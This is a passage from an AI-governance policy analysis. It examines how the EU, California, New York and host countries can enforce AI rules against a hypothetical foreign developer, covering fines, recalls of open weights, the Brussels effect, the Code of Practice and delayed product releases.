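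Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security. Virkkunen left out certain companies that had already been in close contact with her officials. Cornelißen (2026) similarly reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to companies outside the informal talks. Receiving a request therefore did not necessarily mean that a company was more dangerous than its competitors.

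Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says the AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring one. Euractiv describes a similar procedure under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request before it fines a company for silence. However, the Act's wording seems to allow a fine for ignoring the first request.

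On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could use its strongest power to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. The Commission has since been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not appear to have ordered any model off the market.

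The Commission has few people for this work. Its AI Office has more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36, while McNeil reports that 38 additional people would monitor AI companies. These figures may describe different groups. Whether the number is 36, 38 or just over 40, the Commission has little more than one specialist for each company it wrote to in August. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

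The AI Office has some outside help. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had earlier offered the agency access to Mythos, so the testing is weak evidence that the Commission could gain access to a model if its developer refused.

### How large can the fines be?

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do this only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's side. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

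Alder's turnover is $2 billion, so its ceiling is $60 million. The €15 million figure matters only for providers with turnover below €500 million, but it can hurt them badly. For a laboratory with annual revenue of €60 million, it is a quarter of that revenue.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Alder's ceiling | Who can impose or seek it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $60 million | The Commission imposes it; the Court of Justice can review it |
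| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | The attorney general, through a court |
| New York, RAISE | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million | The attorney general, through a court |

A million dollars is 0.05% of Alder's annual revenue. The American penalties could add up to more if a court counted many violations. SB 53, for example, does not specify whether a safety plan that stays unpublished for a year is one violation or 365. California employees can also sue over retaliation against whistleblowers, but ordinary citizens cannot collect the penalties in either state.

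Losing the market could cost Alder much more than any of these fines. Suppose it earns $500 million a year from customers in the EU. The maximum EU fine equals about 44 days of those sales, so a two-month withdrawal order would cost more. But the Commission could justify a fine more easily, because a fine does not cut off thousands of European businesses from a service they use.

Neither American law expressly lets officials order a model off the market. New York's attorney general might be able to get a model withdrawn under an older state law, which lets her ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law in New York. The court would still need jurisdiction over Alder.

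### A company with no local assets

Suppose Alder has closed its Paris office and the Commission fines it $60 million. Under the EU treaties, the Commission can enforce a fine through the civil courts of any member state, which check little more than whether the decision is authentic. The Commission has no such right in country A.

Foreign courts often refuse to collect another government's fines. Chief Justice John Marshall gave the classic American statement of this principle in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." California and New York both have statutes for recognising foreign money judgments, but the statutes exclude fines and penalties. The Commission would therefore also have trouble collecting a fine from Alder's bank account in Los Angeles. California would face a similar problem if it tried to collect a penalty in country A.

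But a company that still sells in the EU usually has some assets there. If a bank in Paris pays Alder at the end of each month, the unpaid bill is property that a French bailiff can seize, and the bank would have to pay the Commission instead. Card payments may also be seizable. If a European payment company collects Alder's $500 million a year and passes it on weekly, it owes Alder nearly $10 million just before each payout. The Commission could probably seize that amount once, before Alder asked its customers to pay in advance to a bank in country A.

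### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

European privacy regulators have already tried to collect fines from Clearview AI, an American company. Clearview copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition database that it sells to police forces. The database includes Europeans, and EU privacy law can cover foreign companies that monitor people in the Union.

| Country | Announced | Fine | Later developments |
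|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | A tribunal cancelled it in October 2023; a higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in May 2023, because Clearview had not shown that it obeyed the first decision |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | The regulator threatened up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

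EU countries have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, including the French addition. When the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company in October 2025, it said that EU authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. Clearview's chief legal officer had called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable", and said that the company had no office or customers in the EU.

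That last point limits what we can learn from the case about AI models. European regulators based their claims on the people in the photographs, not on sales, and Clearview had no European income to protect. Alder does have European income, so ignoring a fine would risk its customers' payments and a withdrawal order, neither of which mattered much to Clearview.

Regulators had more success against a Clearview user that could not leave their jurisdiction. In February 2021, Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (roughly €250,000) for using Clearview unlawfully. The AI Act gives a French bank no comparable duty to check whether Alder has met its obligations as a model provider, so the Commission cannot pressure Alder by fining the bank for buying from it.

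The Dutch regulator also said it would investigate whether Clearview's directors were personally liable, and noyb filed its complaint partly to reach Clearview's managers. Personal liability could make it risky for executives to travel to the Netherlands, which may matter more to them than a fine that nobody can collect. However, the AI Act's penalties for general-purpose models apply to the provider, not to its directors.

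### 4chan's refusal to answer

In 2025 the British regulator Ofcom made an even simpler demand of 4chan, an American message board. It asked for 4chan's assessment of the risk of illegal content and for information about its worldwide revenue. 4chan provided neither, and on 13 October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days.

4chan's lawyer had already said that his client would not pay. In August 4chan and another website had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing among other things that its demands violated American free-speech rights. Ofcom still fined 4chan a further £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for failing to check users' ages.

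A foreign developer could also leave the AI Office's information requests unanswered. 4chan has British users, but no British office and probably little British income, so Ofcom's fines give it no strong reason to answer. Its position is much closer to that of a small foreign laboratory that publishes its weights for free and has no European customers to lose than to that of a developer that earns $500 million a year in the EU.

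Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a website, or to order internet providers and app stores to restrict access to it. The EU AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, asked two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them, with immediate effect, to stop processing Italian users' data.

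The order applied to a service that sent Italians' conversations to DeepSeek's servers, not to the weights of R1, the model that made the chatbot popular. DeepSeek had published those weights ten days before the order under a licence that let almost anyone use them, and Microsoft had added R1 to its own cloud service the day before the order. An Italian company could use R1 there or on its own machines without sending DeepSeek anything.

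In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case about whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot can invent facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek accepted binding commitments, including clearer warnings. The companies that had denied the Garante's authority negotiated with another Italian regulator within a year. This regulator's demand was much easier to meet, because a company can add a warning in Italian without changing where it stores its data.

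### Withdrawing an API and recalling a file

A withdrawal order works well for a model that customers use through an API. Alder can close its EU accounts and refuse new ones within minutes, wherever its servers are. The Commission can check this from Brussels by trying to open an account. Some users will get around the block with a VPN, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to rely on one. If Alder refuses to close the accounts, the Commission can fine it, but the fine would be difficult to collect.

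However, Alder cannot disable copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. If its model has a trillion parameters, the file is about two terabytes. A company in Milan with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download it in less than four and a half hours, and can then run the model without any contact with Alder.

The Act defines the recall of an AI *system* as a measure to get the system back, take it out of service or disable its use, but it does not define the recall of a model. If the same definition applies to models, Alder could delete its download page, ask users to erase their copies and stop offering updates, but it could not make the company in Milan comply. Changing the licence would not help much either, because many open licences cannot be revoked for people who already have the file.

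The Commission cannot fairly fine Alder for failing to do something impossible, but it could fine Alder for the breach that made the recall necessary. Its best chance of containing open weights is therefore before publication, but its authority is weakest then because Alder may not yet have placed the model on the market.

An order issued after a model's weights are published can still reduce the number of users. The weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill seven chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, so few people can run it at home without first compressing it heavily. Most European customers would use a copy on another company's computers, and that company is often much easier to find than the developer.

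### Cloud firms, app stores and model hosts

Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission cannot use it against these companies merely because they carry Alder's model. A French cloud firm that offers Alder's open weights through its own API may have no duty to stop when the Commission orders Alder to withdraw them. It would have to stop if it became the model's provider and received its own order.

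The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, gives regulators a less direct route. A company that stores files for others can lose its protection from liability if it knows that a file is illegal and does not act quickly. The law defines illegal content broadly, so weights that Alder supplies in breach of the AI Act might qualify. A model host such as Hugging Face could then remove Alder's page or block downloads from the EU. No court appears to have decided whether a breach of the AI Act can make model weights illegal content.

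Removing Alder's page would not remove every copy. Users often upload compressed or slightly altered versions under new names. A host can automatically recognise an exact duplicate by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner used the same law to report DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it transferred user data to China. The companies had to review the report and decide what to do, but the report did not itself oblige them to remove the app. Removing the app would still have left DeepSeek's website and R1's weights available.

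Regulators have stronger powers over an AI system, such as a chatbot built on the model. According to the European Commission, the AI Office enforces the rules for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. Under EU product law, these authorities can require internet companies to restrict access to a website as a last resort against a serious risk. The Commission could probably use this power against Alder's own chatbot, and German officials could use it against the assistant that the Singapore company sells to hotels. Neither restriction would affect the company in Milan that runs the weights on its own servers.

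## Do developers comply, or withhold their models?

The leading American developers have mostly stayed in the EU and accepted its rules for AI models. They have released some products there months late and withheld a few, but privacy law explains far more of these cases than the AI Act does. The record under the AI Act is still short, because the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the model rules until August 2026.

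### Five conditions for the Brussels effect

A company that has to follow a strict rule for its European customers may find it cheapest to follow the rule everywhere. Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The EU doesn't need other governments to agree, because companies apply its rules abroad for commercial reasons.

Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels Effect. The EU must have a large market, regulators who can write and enforce good rules, and stricter standards than other places. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers, rather than to something that can, such as investors' money. The company must also find it impractical to make a separate version for Europe.

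Market size is the condition the EU meets most easily. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put the EU at 15% or more of the global AI market. Its regulatory capacity is weaker because the Commission has few specialists, though it can impose large fines. The EU is stricter than California on copyright and training data, but California's law is more explicit about models that a company uses only internally, so the EU has little regulation of internal use that could spread abroad.

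European businesses can change AI suppliers, although consumers will not leave Europe to get a better chatbot. Zhang (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, gives the example of Floxy, an Estonian company that cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. European companies are switching to Chinese models mainly because of price and a fear of losing access to American ones, not because of the AI Act. Still, a developer that raised its European prices to pay for compliance could lose customers to models whose weights anyone can download.

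### Can a developer sell two versions?

Non-divisibility matters most for AI models, and it varies a lot from one duty to another. Siegmann and Anderljung treat it as a comparison of profits outside the EU. Leaving aside some smaller costs, a company will sell its EU version everywhere if:

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − D

R₁ is the revenue the EU version would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of complying there. R₂ and V₂ are the corresponding amounts for a version that ignores the EU's rules. D is the cost of maintaining two versions.

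Suppose a developer, Alder, leaves opted-out newspapers and books out of its training data, and the slightly weaker model earns 1% less outside the EU. Alder has $2 billion in revenue, $500 million of it from the EU, so it would lose $15 million a year elsewhere. Training a separate model for those other markets would take 83 million chip-hours, or about $167 million at $2 an hour, so Alder would rather accept the $15 million loss.

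Alder could also split the model late, by training nine-tenths of the way on permitted data and then finishing a separate copy with the opted-out material for customers outside Europe. The extra computation would cost only about $17 million, but Alder would also have to refine and test both versions. If that added $5 million, a single model would still be slightly cheaper. A developer that sells mostly outside Europe, or loses more than 1% of its revenue there, might well choose to split.

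| What the EU rule affects | Can Alder confine the change to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Only with a second run or a late split |
| Security of the weights | No, if every market uses the same file |
| Risk tests | Hardly, since the results describe the same model everywhere |
| Published summaries | No, because anyone can read them |
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes |
| Refusals and other safeguards | Often, through post-training or filters |
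| Features and sign-up | Yes, by the customer's location |

Anthropic already sells different versions of one product. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as a version of Claude Mythos with guardrails. Anthropic separated the two versions by how dangerous they are rather than by country, but a company could use the same method to give Europe a version with stricter safeguards.

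Data rules can also keep one region's data out of a model that is the same everywhere. After Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court, X agreed permanently not to train Grok on personal data from EU users' public posts, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. X could still use posts from Texas, but users there also get a model trained on less data from Europeans.

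### The 2022 forecast and what followed

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast when the draft AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models. They thought a Brussels effect was likely for some of these models, depending partly on whether legislators covered them and whether compliance required "early forking", a change to something fundamental such as pre-training.

Legislators covered models trained abroad, but mostly with duties to document the model and manage its risks. These duties rarely require developers to make a separate version early in development, which should help the rules spread. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reported research that found nearly half the companies citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it. This is decent evidence of the Act's influence, but a company can cite a law without changing what it does.

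The EU's influence on frontier developers' behavior is harder to show. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety work fits the EU's Code of Practice. But OpenAI and Anthropic both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Code existed. California's SB 53 requires similar frameworks, and legislators could have taken the idea from the companies as easily as from the EU.

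The forecast was less accurate on China. Siegmann and Anderljung expected little effect there because the dominant Chinese companies mostly operated at home or already sold separate products abroad. Since then, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published model weights that people in both China and the EU can download. Both markets now get the same product, but this has not led its developers to sign up to the EU's rules.

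One of the paper's less prominent predictions was that companies might take longer to put their products on the EU market, and several did.

### Critics of the Brussels effect

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued in 2022 that the effect would be limited, because companies build many AI systems for local use and can adapt them to each country. This is a good argument about software that marks exams or scores loan applications, but it is weaker for a frontier model, because the expensive part is common to every market.

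Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, dispute the legitimacy of the Brussels effect. They read Bradford as treating a company's compliance as a sign that it accepts European values. They think companies comply because they would otherwise lose money, and summarise the choice as "obey or pay". Meta gets roughly a quarter of its revenue from Europe and has been fined heavily for breaching EU privacy law, including a record €1.2 billion in 2023.

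The critics are right that compliance does not prove agreement. But a regulator that wants Alder to protect its weights does not need Alder to share European values, and "obey or pay" is a fair description of how market access is supposed to work. Their criticism is stronger for people outside the EU, who get a product shaped by a law they had no vote on. Even so, some of their examples, such as Google's browser choice screens and Meta's local storage of European data, are changes that a company can largely keep within Europe.

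### The stay-or-leave calculation

Before deciding how many versions to sell, a developer has to decide whether to sell in the EU at all. It should stay if:

local profit > compliance cost + cost of changes forced on other markets + expected penalties

The table shows this calculation for Alder at two shares of EU revenue. All the figures are invented. The calculation is based on a 30% profit margin before these costs, a $10 million compliance bill, a 1% loss of revenue elsewhere, and a 5% yearly chance of the maximum fine of $60 million.

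| $ million a year (invented) | EU share 25% | EU share 2% |
|---|---|---|
| EU revenue | 500 | 40 |
| EU profit before the costs below | 150 | 12 |
| Compliance cost | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of changes forced on other markets | 15 | 19.6 |
| Expected penalties | 3 | 3 |
| Result | +122 | −20.6 |
| Decision | Stay | Leave |

On these assumptions, Alder breaks even when the EU provides about 5.3% of its revenue, or $106 million. If it could confine every change to Europe at no cost, the break-even share would fall to about 2.2%. Making changes easy to confine to Europe therefore keeps more developers in the EU market, but it stops them from carrying the EU's rules into other markets.

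A developer deciding whether to stay in the EU should count only the extra cost of complying there. If Alder already writes a safety framework for California, adapting it for the EU may cost much less than $10 million, so similar laws elsewhere make staying cheaper. Competitors also affect the decision, because they can win the customers of a developer that leaves.

Smaller countries' markets give developers less reason to comply. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that developers may leave the UK if it demands things they don't already do. It recommends aligning with existing international commitments and with the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems. This would add little to developers' costs, but it would also leave the UK little power to set its own rules.

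Alder could also delay releasing its new model in the EU instead of leaving. At a 25% share, it earns $12.5 million a month there before these costs. A three-month delay would cost at most $37.5 million, and probably much less if customers kept paying for its older model. Delay is therefore a cheap way to finish legal checks or put pressure on regulators.

Developers can easily threaten to leave a market and then stay. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice two years later.

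### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter matters only for the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) now lists 21 full signatories and one partial signatory, xAI.

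| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, among others |

xAI objected to the copyright provisions and said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. It still has to meet the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties, but must prove this in another way. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted by PPC Land.

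Despite its refusal, Meta still offers AI products in the EU, and the Act still binds it. Meta announced its Muse Wonder model in October 2026 without having said whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that this choice would decide how the company files in Europe.

Meta has signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed it. Labelling a picture is inexpensive and easy to confine to one market, which may be why Meta found this code easier to accept.

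No Chinese model developer has signed the labelling code either, according to Zhang, who names the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese-owned signatory. She writes that Chinese developers may run into their own country's limits on sending advanced model weights abroad if they cooperate closely with Brussels to win European customers, but can expect closer checks and less influence over the rules if they stay away.

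For now, developers that have stayed away have not lost the European market. Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into software for managing industrial products. The developers get European users without signing anything, and those users run many of the models on their own machines.

A signature is only moderate evidence of compliance. In a November 2026 open letter, three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The letter is described in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

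### Releases that came late or not at all

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, gives the best count of late releases. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

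GovAI used public sources to judge the main cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases. It tentatively attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

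Companies and commentators have cited different laws for different products:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given | Area of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI assistant, 2024 | Meta paused it in June and launched a text version in March 2025 | Meta cited privacy compliance and scrutiny by the Irish regulator | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Apple held it back on iPhones until spring 2025 | Apple said that rules on opening its devices to competitors could weaken security | Competition |
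| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, 2024 | OpenAI released it about a month late | Press reports pointed to the ban on inferring emotions | AI Act |
| Google's AI Overviews, 2024 | Google launched them in some EU countries ten months after the US | Google and others cited several laws | Privacy, competition and AI Act |
| Meta's Muse agent, 2026 | Meta launched it in December, three months late | No clear reason | Unclear |

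The voice-mode case is the only one in the table that commentators blamed mainly on the AI Act, and that explanation is doubtful. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the Act bans inferring emotions only in workplaces and schools, so the ban's relevance to a general chatbot was unclear. By then OpenAI had already announced the feature's release in the EU, although the ban had not changed.

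StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026) dates Muse's American launch to 8 September. *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) mentions continuing concerns about privacy and the agent's access to users' data, but that does not establish why Meta waited.

According to CEPA, a think tank, many European policymakers suspected that companies were withholding products to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent. GovAI's data fits caution better, though a cautious company could also welcome the political effect. Images, audio and video faced greater barriers than text, as one would expect if companies were worried about personal data. The UK, whose privacy law is very similar to the EU's, had fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance.

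Delays have also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no public release that the four companies had delayed or withheld in the EU or UK. Even when releases were delayed before then, Europeans could often use the model another way. For example, Anthropic opened the Claude 3 Opus web app in the EU 71 days late, at a time when it was the highest-performing model, but European software developers could use the API from the first day.

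John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, told Markeviciute (2026) that policymakers should weigh possible delays when they design rules (*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The European consumer organisation BEUC puts the responsibility on companies. Its spokesman said that "it is not for legislation to bend to new features", TechRepublic reported.

### Licences that exclude the EU

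Some developers publish weights but refuse to license them in Europe. Meta did this with the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and with Llama 4 in April 2025. It had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation, and its main dispute at the time was about training on Europeans' personal data.

Meta's clause denies a Llama 4 licence to people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, but it does not apply to end users of products that contain the model. A company in Texas can therefore build an assistant on Llama 4 and sell it in Berlin. The Commission requires a clear exclusion from the Union market before responsibility moves from the developer to someone else, and Meta's clause probably does not meet that requirement.

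The Chinese company Tencent went further with several of its Hunyuan models. Their licence excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea from the permitted territory and also forbids using the models' output there. This comes much closer to meeting the Commission's test. The licence gives no reason for excluding these places, so attributing the exclusion to the AI Act would be a guess.

A programmer in Lyon can still run a copy in breach of either licence, but a large European company with a legal department is much more likely to comply. The licences therefore mostly keep the models from the users who are easiest to regulate.

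### Claude Mythos and access for EU bodies

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because of security risks, not European rules. In April 2026, it announced that the model could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The restriction left EU officials worried about a model they could not examine.

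In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing because of the short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that once the AI Office's powers began in August, it would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

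Anthropic agreed in principle soon afterwards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Glasswing. According to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the two sides still had to settle the terms and a secure way to connect.

Within days of Fable 5's public release in June, the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export control directive restricting access by foreign nationals, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos for everyone, saying it could not reliably comply. Later that month, OpenAI confined the first, limited release of a new model to the United States.

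The government later lifted the measures against Anthropic, but they had cut off European customers faster than any EU rule has. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after the announcement. It received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine adds that ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

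Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and the Commission has not said whether pressure made the difference.

### Trade pressure from Washington

Enforcing rules through market access can also expose the EU to retaliation, because the US government backs the largest developers. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules aimed at American technology companies. That December his trade office named European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, that could face restrictions in return. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed its digital laws, from entering the United States.

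Most of this pressure concerned digital taxes, competition law and the rules for online platforms. The AI Act has been a smaller target, although Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code.

The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year, so one extra percentage point of tariffs would come to about €5 billion, more than 80 times the largest fine the Commission could impose on Alder. A carmaker in Stuttgart could have to pay for a dispute over an AI company's documentation, and the German government would surely raise this in Brussels.

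Alder itself has its seat in country A, so the US government would have little reason to defend it. The EU may therefore find it easier to act against a mid-sized developer from a less powerful country than against OpenAI, even if OpenAI's models pose more risk.

It is hard to tell how much the pressure has achieved. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but it cited European competitiveness as the reason, and many European companies had asked for a delay. The Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, EU officials hoped that a weakened Trump would make a deal more likely.

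### Has anyone left California or New York?

No developer appears to have withdrawn a frontier model from California because of SB 53, or announced that it will leave New York because of RAISE. RAISE does not apply until January 2027, so the lack of departures from New York is still weak evidence that developers will stay.

Developers have clear reasons to comply in California rather than withhold their models. The penalties are small, and developers can use much of the same paperwork elsewhere. The largest developers are also based in the state, so they would remain under its jurisdiction even if they stopped selling there.

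Companies withhold products from individual states when the law is costly enough. In 2018 Google didn't offer a popular feature that matched users' selfies with paintings in Illinois or Texas. Both states restrict the collection of face data, and in Illinois ordinary people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If a million people in Illinois had used the feature, it could in theory have cost Google $1 billion. SB 53 and RAISE give ordinary users no similar right to sue, so a developer has much less reason to block customers in California or New York.

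## What would a rule based on the place of training catch?

If country B regulated AI training on its territory, its rules could apply to Alder before there was a model to sell, and would still apply if Alder never sold the model. But Alder could avoid them by training elsewhere. New York's "developed" clause is partly such a rule. The federal government came closer to a full one in 2023 and 2024, but has since given it up.

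### How a host country could regulate a run

Country B has a power over Alder that the European Commission lacks, because Country B's inspectors can enter the building where the chips are. Country B can also regulate the building's owner, who cannot move the building abroad the way a developer can move a model.

A data centre usually needs planning permission and a grid connection, so country B could attach conditions to permits the owner already needs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests licensing data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. The operator would have to account for the chips it buys, protect its customers' models from theft and refuse to rent to unlicensed AI companies.

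The operator could also report on its customers. It may not know what Alder is computing, since a climate simulation can also use thousands of chips, but it knows how many chips Alder rents and for how long. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. Country B could therefore ask for the name of every customer that books more than that. Alder's run takes 83 million, so Alder would have to split the work between several operators or countries to avoid being reported.

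Trager and colleagues would also license developers and large training runs. Before a run above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, Alder would have to tell the regulator about its training method, data and hardware, and Alder or an outside evaluator would assess the risks of the planned model. This assessment is partly guesswork because the model cannot yet be tested. Country B could get better evidence by making Alder pause at fixed points in the run, test the partly trained model and continue only if the results were acceptable.

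### The American reporting duty

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing very large models or intended to. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Whether or not it sold the model, a company had to describe its current and planned training, its protection of the weights, and the results of tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

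The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power. Alder's cluster sustains half that speed, but chips rarely reach their maximum. If Alder's chips reach 40% of theirs, the cluster's theoretical maximum is 1.25×10^20 operations a second, so the owner of an identical cluster in Texas would have had to report it.

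The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent known developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), under which companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. A report due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October, so it would include a training run starting on 1 August, three and a half months before the run began. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

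The paperwork would have been light. BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 reported. But the proposal only required companies to give information and did not let BIS stop a training run that looked dangerous.

The September proposal also depended more on nationality than on the place of training. It covered American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and individuals located in the United States. An American company would have had to report a run at its branch in Malaysia. Alder, as a foreign company, could probably have rented chips in Texas without reporting its run.

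### Foreign customers of American clouds

Biden's order tried to reach foreign developers through the companies that rent them chips. Those companies are well placed to report because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud companies on 29 January 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report large AI training runs. The Commerce Secretary could also have restricted customers from particular countries. If Alder had rented its 50,000 chips in Texas, the US government would have learned its name and that it was training a large model. A reseller in Singapore would have had to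 pass on the same information or lose its American supplier.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, about a year after BIS sent out its survey. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. The identity checks for cloud customers could return more easily than the reports on training, because the checks also rest on Executive Order 13984 from 2021. BIS noted that Executive Order 14110 built on that earlier order.

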